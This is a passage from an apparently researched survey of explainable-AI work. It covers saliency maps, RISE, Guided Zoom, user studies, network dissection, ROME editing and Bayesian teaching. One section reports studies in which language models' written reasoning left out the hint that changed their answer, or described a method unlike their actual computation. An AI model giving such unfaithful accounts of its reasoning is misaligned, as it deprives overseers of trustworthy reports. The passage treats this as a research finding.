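averaged over many sentences, where λ sets how much the reward counts. Suppose the program gives "bronzed cowbird" a probability of 0.05 after reading "this is a black bird" and 0.30 after reading "this is a black bird with a red eye". Training then makes the network more likely to mention the eye. Hendricks and colleagues had to borrow a technique from reinforcement learning for this step, because ordinary training cannot work backward through a choice between whole words.

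Two experienced bird watchers ranked five sentences for each of 91 photographs, with each sentence coming from a different version of the system. The full method had the best average rank, 2.78, compared with 3.11 for plain descriptions. Random ranking would give an average of 3, so the advantage was small.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection", which explains how a network reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because a sentence about the activation of "filter 2" would mean nothing to most users. But a justification can cite evidence that isn't there. In one of their experiments, they gave the network that wrote the explanations a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", and it justified the label with colors that were not in the picture.

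A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), added a "critic", a model that checks whether each feature mentioned in a sentence appears in the photograph. If a sentence mentions a red belly, the critic can check whether the photograph shows one, but not whether the classifier used that feature.

### Pointing and justification

The bird sentences had another weakness as training data: people had written them to describe the birds, not to give reasons. For *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected two datasets of reasons.

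VQA-X contains 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about 28,180 photographs. Park and colleagues avoided questions whose answers are hard to explain, such as the color of a banana, and looked for ones that a child under nine could not answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. ACT-X contains 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. Contributors completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because..." in at least ten words, without naming the activity. For some photographs in each dataset, people also outlined the regions that justified the answer.

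The Berkeley system first answers the question. A second network then takes the photograph, the question and the answer, and gives a weight to each cell of a 14-by-14 grid laid over the photograph. It points to the cells with the highest weights and uses the weighted cells to write a reason, one word at a time. When asked whether a meal was healthy, the system answered "no", mentioned the hot dog and toppings in its reason, and highlighted the hot dog. The network was never taught where to point, but learned the weights that best helped it write reasons like those people had given.

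Park and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people judge if the system had answered correctly. The system was right in half the cases. Participants saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the system's answer. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.0% on VQA-X and from 51.5% to 80.5% on ACT-X.

These gains probably overstate how much the explanations would help in practice, because an explanation can give away the system's answer. If a participant is told that the correct answer is "mowing lawn" and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, the participant knows that the system was wrong. An analyst looking at drone video doesn't have the correct answer to compare with the explanation.

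The pointing maps had a correlation of 0.34 with the regions people had outlined in VQA-X and 0.39 in ACT-X, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The answering network's own internal weights for parts of the photograph had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.01. Park and colleagues count the difference as an improvement, which it is if the aim is to show people good evidence for an answer. But it also suggests that the system pointed to places a person would have looked, even where the answering network had given most weight to others.

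### Finding the important pixels with random masks

Members of the Berkeley team at Boston University wanted saliency maps that reflected the classifier's own behavior. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued that researchers cannot test such maps by comparing them with regions people have marked. For example, a network might recognize cars partly by the road beneath them. An accurate map would then highlight the road and score worse against a box that a person drew around the car.

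RISE treats the classifier as a black box. It hides random parts of a photograph thousands of times and records how the classifier responds:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, blending the edges, and cut out a piece of the right size at a random position. This piece is the mask.
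3. Darken the photograph wherever the mask hides it, run the classifier, and record the probability of the class in question.
4. Repeat with new masks, 4,000 or 8,000 times depending on the network.
5. Give each pixel a score by adding up the masks, each weighted by the probability it produced.

The coarse grid reduces the number of possible masks, and the blended edges avoid sharp outlines that could confuse the classifier. The score of a pixel x is

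S(x) ≈ [f(I₁)·M₁(x) + f(I₂)·M₂(x) + … + f(I_N)·M_N(x)] / (N · E[M]).

N is the number of masks, and Mᵢ(x) is the value of mask i at that pixel, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible). Iᵢ is the photograph with that mask applied, f(Iᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to the class, and E[M] is the average mask value, which is 0.5 here. The score is roughly the average probability across the masks that leave the pixel visible.

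For example, suppose four masks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A pixel on the cat's ear is visible under the masks that gave 0.9 and 0.8, so its score is (0.9 + 0.8) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.85. A pixel on the sofa is visible under the masks that gave 0.8 and 0.3, so its score is 0.55, which is also the average of all four probabilities. An unimportant pixel therefore gets a score near the average instead of zero, and with few masks it can look important by chance.

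A classifier reported a cow as well as sheep in a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training photographs may have contained few black sheep. An engineer could respond by adding photographs of black sheep to the training data.

They also introduced two tests that need no human judges. The deletion test blacks out pixels from the highest importance score to the lowest and runs the classifier after each step. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly. The test measures the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed, so lower is better. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1 and 0 as each third of the photograph is blacked out, the area is about 0.28. A poor map that produced 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0 would have an area of about 0.62. The insertion test starts with a blurred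 photograph and restores the most important pixels first, so a higher area is better.

The table gives average scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, for a network called ResNet50. The sliding square is a simple method that covers one patch of the image at a time. Grad-CAM, from researchers on the BBN team, makes a map by measuring how strongly the output depends on features inside the network.

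| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both tests, but they may favor it because it measures importance by hiding pixels and the tests do much the same. It also needs thousands of classifier runs for each photograph and sometimes produces noisy maps. All such tests give the classifier images unlike any it was trained on. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that restoring an oval patch on a plain background could lead a classifier to label the image a balloon.

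### Guided Zoom

The Boston researchers also used saliency maps to correct a classifier's mistakes. When a classifier gets a dog's breed wrong, the right breed is often among its next few guesses. On one set of dog photographs, an ordinary network's top guess was right 86.9% of the time, but its top five guesses included the right breed 98.9% of the time. *Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018) chose between these guesses by checking the evidence for each.

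They first made a saliency map of each training photograph that the network had classified correctly. They cut out a patch around the most important point, covered that point with a black square and made a new map to find the next most important patch, up to three in all. For a bird, these might be the head, the tail and a wing. They then trained a second network to recognize the class from the patches alone.

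For a new photograph, Guided Zoom takes the top three or five guesses and finds the patches that support each one. The second network estimates how likely each patch is to belong to the guessed class. The final score weights the original probability by 0.4 and the estimates for the three patches by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Suppose the original network gives a yellow-throated vireo a probability of 0.5 and a yellow-breasted chat 0.4. The second network gives the vireo's patches probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chat's 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the original probability has a weight of 0.4 and the patches have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the vireo scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.34 and the chat scores 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.57, so the answer changes to the chat.

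The table compares the results Turek presented in 2021 with those of RA-CNN, an earlier method that zooms in on one part of a photograph but does not check evidence this way.

| Photographs | Ordinary network | Guided Zoom | RA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 87.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 88.2% |

Bargal and colleagues give slightly higher figures for dogs and aircraft, 88.4% and 89.1%. On the bird photographs, the method removed about one error in seven. Some of the gain may come from looking more closely at small details, since RA-CNN did about as well on birds. Still, the saliency maps must have contained information about the classes, or the patches would not have helped. No users took part, so the result does not show that the maps would help a person find the same errors.

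### SRI's guessing game

SRI tested its explanations by giving people a task. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), Ray, Yao and colleagues built a game in which the software secretly picks one of several similar photographs, and the player asks it questions to find out which. The software's answers are often wrong, so the player must decide which to believe. If it answers "5" to "How many people?", a heat map might show that it has mistaken other objects for people.

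In one version, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games with 20 photographs each. They could spend extra points to see explanations. Players won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. But they chose when to use them, and did so in 61% of the earlier games and 91% of the later ones, so practice could explain some of the difference.

A controlled version avoided this problem. On Mechanical Turk, 69 people played 1,469 games, each with five photographs, and those who received explanations alternated between sessions with and without them. Ray and colleagues report a gain of eight percentage points in the share of games won, from 61% to 69%. The 61% figure comes from first sessions only and includes people who never saw an explanation. Among people who saw explanations, the win rate was 64% in sessions without them and 69% in sessions with them, a gain of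 five points.

Heat maps alone made no significant difference. The most useful explanations were the software's answers to five related questions, and players who saw them won 71% of games. If the answers contradict each other, a player has good reason to doubt the original one and doesn't need to interpret a heat map to notice.

Other people rated whether the explanations were correct. Incorrect explanations reduced the win rate, apparently because they made players doubt correct answers. Correct explanations did not raise the win rate overall, but they helped when most of the software's answers in a game were wrong.

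### Predicting when the software will fail

A second SRI study, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), found a similar pattern. Its 90 participants predicted whether a system would answer a question correctly. A control group received no explanations. The other five groups each received a different form of explanation: heat maps; highlighted objects; a combination of labeled boxes, diagrams and text; a heat map they could redraw; or everything at once.

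People with explanations made better predictions, but the improvement was statistically significant only when the system was wrong. That is the more useful case, because users gain most from knowing when to ignore an answer. But in the same case, the more helpful people rated an explanation, the less accurate their predictions were.

The group that received all the explanations was no more accurate than the others, and some of its members said afterward that the information was overwhelming or contradictory. Members of this group completed an average of 56 predictions in sessions of up to an hour, compared with 275 in the control group. Some of that time went to rating the explanations, which the control group didn't have to do.

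Some of the information that helped these users may have come from people rather than the system. Alipour and colleagues produced the labels and text by finding the regions the network had weighted most heavily and looking up what people had written about them. A sentence about a man holding a racket could therefore be correct even if the network had not recognized the racket.

### BBN's case for interaction

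The Raytheon BBN team's project was called EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System). Besides linking single neurons to concepts, the team tried many ways for people and software to explain things to each other. The team's retrospective, *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), reports that explanations shown next to an answer helped people estimate how competent a system was, but helped only slightly with predicting whether a particular answer would be right.

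Explanations worked better for teaching people about birds. When a learner confused two species, the software showed a small region in each photograph that, if swapped, would push the classifier from one species toward the other. This addresses Miller's question of why the bird is one species rather than another. Learners then identified new birds from memory, getting 78.8% right after these explanations, 74.3% after Grad-CAM maps and 71.1% without explanations.

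The team also tried explaining a question-answering system as a whole with rules written by people, an idea it credits to Gary Klein of the psychology team. It told participants, for example, that the system was almost always right when the answer was a sport or an animal, and almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. Accuracy in predicting the system's success was 63.9% among the roughly 200 people who received these rules and 61.4% among the roughly 200 who did not. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though the rules were based on a study of the system's errors.

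In other experiments, people gave explanations to the software. For 6% of the training images, they marked the regions that mattered, and the team trained a network to rely on those regions. Its accuracy was 46.7% on a test that penalizes guessing the most common answer, compared with 41.2% for an earlier approach that used the same base network.

From this work, Ferguson and colleagues concluded that an explanation should be a medium through which people and software interact. If the software changes its behavior to match a user's edits to an explanation, the user can give it instructions by editing. An analyst could delete "shadows" from the reasons for a "loading" label, and the software would stop using them. The preprint abstract of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* adds that many other XAI teams were getting better results when users interacted with explanations, which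 motivated BBN's change of direction.

The team's own evidence for this attractive idea is thin. The bird lessons used fixed explanations, and the experiments closest to the final proposal were still at an early stage. SRI's results also give reason for caution, because people who could redraw the heat map and see how the answer changed were more confident than the other groups but made less accurate predictions than people who only looked at the map. Editing an explanation can change the software only if the explanation is connected to what the software computes.

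### Whether explanations match the computation

The main issue with all these methods is that a fluent reason or a plausible map may not be faithful to what the network computed. The Berkeley sentences could describe a bird correctly and still be unrelated to the classifier's decision. Some saliency maps depend very little on the classifier, even though software calculates them from it.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of a trained network with random numbers, one layer after another, and made the maps again. A network with random weights can no longer recognize anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change. Maps from Grad-CAM and a basic gradient method did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly did. They resembled the output of a simple edge-tracing program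 that uses no trained network. A person looking at such a map would see the outline of the bird and could easily conclude that the network had found the right evidence.

Some researchers replied that the test itself was flawed. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came from the choice of test images rather than from the saliency methods. Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that maps containing no useful information can pass the test. They also found that features with strong signals tend to remain influential after the later layers are randomized, so even a good map should still look partly the same. These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test alone, but they do not justify judging a map by whether it looks right.

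One could also argue that faithfulness matters less if explanations help people make decisions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do, with nearly 1,000 participants and four methods, including Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, the bird network that Rudin had offered as an interpretable alternative to black boxes.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

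HIVE does not measure faithfulness. A map can show exactly which pixels led a classifier to the wrong species and still convince someone who doesn't know the birds that the answer is right. But the explanations it tested were not very useful for finding errors, which weakens the argument that explanations can be useful without being faithful. The study also found that interpretable models can mislead, since people's judgments about which patches looked alike often differed from the bird network's. Participants still liked having explanations, and would give them up only for a model that was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate.

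SRI's players benefited more from explanations than HIVE's participants, perhaps because the players could ask further questions and compare the answers. HIVE also hid the class names, which made its task harder than most real ones, where an analyst would at least know that the label was "loading".

### Stated reasoning in language models

The same question now applies to language models, many of which write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers have found that this text can leave out what determined the answer, even though it looks like introspection.

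In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models usually gave other reasons for the answer.

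Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its internal computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned that explanation from human-written text, much as the Berkeley network had learned to write about birds.

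## Matching single neurons to concepts, 2017 to 2026

An explanation is more likely to match a network's computation if its words describe the network's own parts. David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others at MIT, a partner in the BBN team, looked for such words by testing what single neurons, or units, respond to. Their method, network dissection, labels a unit "airplane" if it is most active in the parts of photographs that show airplanes.

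### From activations to labels

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, each unit applies the same weights at every position in a photograph. It therefore produces a grid of numbers, which are high wherever the unit's pattern occurs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well these grids outline things that people have names for:

1. Take a collection of photographs with labeled regions. The MIT collection, Broden, combined five datasets and covered 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colors.
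2. Run the network on every photograph and record the unit's output at every position.
3. Find the value that the output exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection.
4. Enlarge each grid to the size of its photograph and keep the region above that value.
5. Compare this region with the region for each concept. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together.
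6. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's region covers 50,000 pixels across the collection, airplanes cover 40,000, and the two share 15,000. Together they cover 50,000 + 40,000 − 15,000 = 75,000 pixels, so the score for "airplane" is 15,000 / 75,000 = 0.20. Sky covers 900,000 pixels and shares 30,000 with the region, so its score is 30,000 / 920,000, or about 0.03. The region contains more sky than airplane, but the unit is labeled "airplane" because the region covers only a small fraction of the sky pixels.

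The threshold of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share only 8% of their area. But a high threshold would exclude common concepts such as sky, because a unit that keeps 0.5% of positions cannot cover all the sky even if every position it keeps is sky. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The scores are therefore better for comparing networks than for confirming a single label.

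People on Mechanical Turk checked the method's labels for units in a version of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, that had been trained on photographs of places. They could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For those units, they accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colors and textures, they accepted 37% of the method's labels and 82% of those written by people.

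### Concepts nobody taught the network

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to more networks. ResNet had units matching the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks generally did better, although the count may favor large networks. Networks trained to recognize places matched more concepts than networks trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help identify it.

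*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports counts for a VGG network trained to recognize 365 kinds of place. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. One unit detected airplanes, although "airplane" was not a training label. In a different photo collection, that unit separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

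These counts are not directly comparable with the 2017 ones because the 2020 study kept the top 1% of values and used software instead of people to mark the concepts. The software's outlines of objects scored only 0.23 on average against human ones, so some of the units' labels may reflect its mistakes.

### Rotating the axes

These matches might mean little if arbitrary mixtures of units matched concepts just as often. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. For example, a rotation might replace a unit for airplanes (a) and a unit for grass (b) with 0.8a + 0.6b and −0.6a + 0.8b. The new pair contains the same information, since later layers can undo the rotation, but neither new unit stands for a single concept.

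The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80% after a random rotation of all 256 units, so training had aligned concepts with single units more often than chance would. Rotation had little effect on accuracy in a similar network, which reached 51.7% with rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones after Zhou and colleagues retrained its later layers. On DARPA's chart, the rotated and original versions would have nearly the same performance but very different explainability.

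The test compared the original units only with random mixtures, so it did not show whether carefully chosen mixtures would match concepts better than single units do. Later researchers tried to find out using sparse dictionaries.

### Removing units from a classifier

A unit labeled "snow" might have no effect on the network's answer. To test this, the 2020 study set units in the VGG network to zero, without retraining it, and measured how well the network could distinguish one kind of place from all others.

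The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four lowered it from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of place fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When Bau and colleagues kept only those 20 units and removed the other 492, the network still recognized ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy but could no longer recognize most other places.

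The results were similar for the other places. They also help explain an earlier finding, cited in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class hurts overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Overall accuracy is an average over hundreds of classes, so losing one class may barely change it.

The labels also made some errors easier to understand. An imperceptible distortion of a ski resort image caused the network to classify it as a bedroom. The distortion reduced activity in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and increased it in those for beds, heads and sofas.

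Bau and colleagues chose the units by their effect on accuracy, not by their labels. The experiment shows that a few units matter for recognizing each place, and the labels suggest why some of them do. It doesn't prove that the "snow" unit helps because it detects snow rather than, for example, any smooth white slope.

### Removing trees and adding doors

The MIT researchers could test labels more directly in networks that produce images. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures by competing with a second network, which learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. If a unit in the generator has the label "tree", switching it off should remove trees from the pictures.

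In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced sets of units on and off and measured the difference in the output. If trees cover 12% of the pixels with the units on and 3% with them off, the effect is nine percentage points. They divided the effect by the object's usual share of pixels to compare rare objects with common ones. Because an object usually depends on several units, they searched for the sets with the largest effect.

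In the 2020 study, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels from generated pictures of churches. The network filled the gaps with the walls and windows that would have been behind the trees. Switching on 20 "door" units added a door that suited the building, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed doors in the wrong places, so the door units alone did not determine the result.

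Some objects were hard to remove. In the 2018 experiments, people and curtains mostly disappeared from conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or fewer. In another GAN, which generated kitchens, a unit for windows often stayed inactive when the picture had a large window, so other units must have been able to produce windows too.

Bau and colleagues also found 20 units, out of 512, that produced visible flaws. Finding them by eye took about ten minutes. Switching them off improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This was a practical repair that a saliency map could not have provided, though the gain for typical images was probably smaller, because the test used images in which the faulty units were highly active.

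### From labeled neurons to sentences

BBN planned to use the labels to give users reasons for the system's answers. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The system would also highlight the parts of the picture associated with the most influential neurons.

Zhou and colleagues describe how to select those neurons when the final step is a weighted sum. The score for a class is

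s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where xₙ is the total activation of unit n and wₙ is its weight for that class. Suppose the "wheel" unit has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, "handlebar" has 3 and 0.4, and "grass" has 5 and 0.1. Their contributions to "bicycle" are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. The explanation should mention wheels and handlebars, even though the grass unit is the most active.

This method has an advantage over Berkeley's, because the contributions come from the calculation that produced the answer. The units' labels are less certain. For one photograph that the classifier correctly labeled "gardening", the top units were labeled person, arm, plate and potted plant. A plate is an odd reason to choose gardening, so that unit may have been mislabeled. In another case, the classifier mistook gardening for cutting vegetables, and the labels showed that a "table" unit had responded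 to the ground, which would help a user spot the error.

In their retrospective, Ferguson and colleagues include lists of feature names among the fixed explanations that had only limited benefits for users.

### What a single label leaves out

Many units respond to more than one thing. One GoogLeNet unit responded to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. Network dissection labels each unit with only its best match, so a user who read the label "jet" would not know that a white egg might also activate the unit.

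The images that activate a unit most strongly may not show everything it responds to. People who saw the top 20 images for one GAN unit called it "sofa", but dissection labeled it "ceiling" because it also often responded to ceilings in a sample of 1,000 images.

The method also can't find concepts missing from its collection, such as the corner of a room, or concepts that several units represent together. Someone who reads only the labeled units may therefore miss much of what determined the network's answer.

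### From towers to facts

DARPA did not start this line of work. The original paper came out in April 2017, a month before the program began, and its acknowledgments do not mention XAI. The extended version by Zhou and colleagues acknowledges the program and lists the same contract number as BBN's retrospective. The 2018 and 2020 dissection papers also acknowledge the program.

The MIT researchers then moved from switching units on and off to changing a network's weights. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treated a layer as a memory that stores pairs of vectors: a key, such as the features at the top of a tower, and a value, such as the shape to draw there. Both are patterns across many units, so the method doesn't need one neuron per concept. To replace the value for a key k, they changed the layer's weights from W₀ to

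W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

Λ sets how the output must change, and C summarizes which features tend to occur together. In the simplest case, the key for tower tops is (1, 0), the key for doors is (0, 1), and C has no effect. The update adds "tree minus spire" multiplied by the first number of the key, so tower tops become trees and doors stay the same. Real keys overlap, and C⁻¹ limits the resulting side effects.

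With this method, one edit made trees grow from the towers of every church the network generated. Ferguson and colleagues present the method as part of their XAI work.

It is also the best-documented link between the program and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) credits the 2020 paper for the formula used to insert a new pair into a layer's memory. The 2022 paper's method, ROME, uses that formula to change a fact in a language model, such as the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris.

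Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. They ran the model on a sentence about the Space Needle, ran it again with noise added to the name, and then restored one internal state at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.60 to 0.05 with noise and rises to 0.35 after a state is restored, that state has an effect of 0.30. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last word fragment of the name, recovered 8.7 points. They concluded that middle layers store facts, and edited one of those layers.

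*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this argument. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), it found that the choice of layer explained 94% of the variation in editing success, while the tracing results explained less than 1%. ROME can change what a model answers, but a successful edit does not prove that the model had stored the fact at the edited location.

### Editing and sparse dictionaries in 2025 and 2026

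Researchers have kept using the editing method despite doubts about the tracing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended it to edit many facts at once across several layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies that version to models that generate text by filling in blanks. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgments, uses ROME with a preset layer and skips causal tracing. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the pattern that ROME leaves in the weights.

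*Through the Looking Glass* describes editing a single feed-forward unit that the language model hardly used, so that it linked two randomly chosen common words. Where the first word occurred, the second rose from 578th to first among the model's predictions. Elsewhere the second word's rank barely changed, and the model's average prediction error rose by 0.25%. The edit was precise, but linking two words is much simpler than changing a fact.

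Sparse dictionary methods address the problem of units with several meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions, each a mixture of units, and rebuilds each activation pattern from just a few of them. In a common version, training minimizes

‖x − Df‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where x is the activation pattern, D contains the directions and f says how much of each to use. The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many directions. Ideally, white ellipsoids and jets would get separate directions even if they share a unit.

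Each direction still needs a label, and that label can be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests labels for both single neurons and sparse autoencoder features with one framework. The shared problem is not evidence that these methods came from DARPA's program.

Results from 2025 were mixed. Lindsey and colleagues used a related kind of sparse feature to study how Claude adds numbers. But in March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

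## Explaining by example, by training data and by simpler models, 2017 to 2021

Labels for neurons can be wrong, and they cover only concepts that someone has named. The Rutgers and Carnegie Mellon teams avoided labels by showing users training examples relevant to a prediction. The teams at the University of Texas at Dallas and Texas A&M combined deep networks with simpler models and took explanations from the simpler models.

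### Examples that teach what the classifier concluded

Bayesian teaching, the Rutgers method, treats an explanation as a lesson. The software knows what the classifier concluded and looks for a few training examples that would lead a learner to the same conclusion, even if that conclusion is wrong. To predict what a learner would conclude, it uses a second program, the learner model. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, give the general formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

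P(D | Θ) = P_L(Θ | D) · P(D) / Σ P_L(Θ | D′) · P(D′).

Θ is the classifier's conclusion and D is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that the learner model reaches that conclusion after seeing D, and P(D) expresses any advance preference among sets, such as for small ones. The sum runs over all candidate sets D′, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a photograph of a barn with a weathervane that a classifier had labeled "flagpole". Suppose the software can choose between two pairs of examples, each with one flagpole and one barn. The first pair is a thin pole above a roof and a barn with a bare roof. The learner model gives the photograph a score of 0.6 for matching the flagpole and 0.2 for matching the barn, so it would answer "flagpole"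 with a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. For the second pair, a close-up of a flag and a barn with a weathervane, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so the probability is 0.20. If neither pair is preferred in advance, the first gets a teaching probability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.20), or about 0.79, and the software would normally show that one.

In the study, the software chose two examples of each category from about a million combinations. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to pixels instead of whole pictures, and found that the result was mathematically equivalent to RISE, the random-mask method from the Berkeley team.

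The learner model was almost the same network as the classifier, not a model of human thinking. Yang and colleagues justified this by showing that people and the network had trouble telling the same categories apart.

### Tests with photographs and chest x-rays

Yang and colleagues tested the method with 631 people on Mechanical Turk. Each saw 150 photographs and guessed which of two labels the classifier had chosen. The classifier was wrong about 100 of the photographs, a much larger share than users would normally see. The table compares people who received no explanation with people who received well-chosen examples and saliency maps.

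| Correct guesses about the classifier | No explanation (76 people) | Examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the classifier would give the same answer they would, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Explanations weakened this assumption, so people anticipated more of the classifier's errors but also doubted more of its correct answers.

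The overall gain depends on how often the classifier was wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had guessed at the same rates, the group without explanations would have scored about 80% and the group with them about 75%. At these rates, explanations raise the overall score only if the classifier is wrong more than about 36% of the time. An analyst might still want explanations if missing an error does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

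The saliency maps accounted for both the better error detection and the extra doubt. Seeing examples made no significant difference overall. But when the classifier was right, people who saw well-chosen examples predicted its answers better than people who saw random ones. Examples were most useful for unfamiliar categories, such as similar breeds of terrier. The learner model could also predict which sets of examples would help people, but again only when the classifier was right, which is when users had less need of a warning.

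Folke and colleagues tried the method on x-rays with seven radiology residents and a medical student. The classifier looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which Turek describes as a common battlefield injury. He lists the work as a collaboration between Rutgers and GE Healthcare. With each x-ray, participants saw four training examples: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. They then predicted the classifier's answer and were right about six of eight x-rays on average, although the classifier was wrong about half of them.

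This result is weak evidence of the examples' effect, because every participant saw them in this part of the study and there was no comparison group. Participants also saw a map of where the network had detected signs of a collapsed lung in the x-ray they were judging. The classifier based its answer on the same map, so a bright area was a strong hint about that answer.

A later part of the study did include a comparison, in which participants decided whether they would certify the classifier for similar x-rays. They did so in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Adding examples to the map made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications, participants said they agreed with the classifier's answer, so they had probably misread the x-ray too. Their trust was fairly appropriate, but it seems to have depended more on their own diagnoses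 than on the examples.

### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Bayesian teaching selects examples that would teach well, which may not be the ones that shaped the classifier. According to Gunning and Aha, the Carnegie Mellon team, which worked on autonomy, wanted to answer questions about an agent such as "what training data were most responsible for this choice?" Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) developed a method for identifying such data in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, but tested it mainly on image classifiers.

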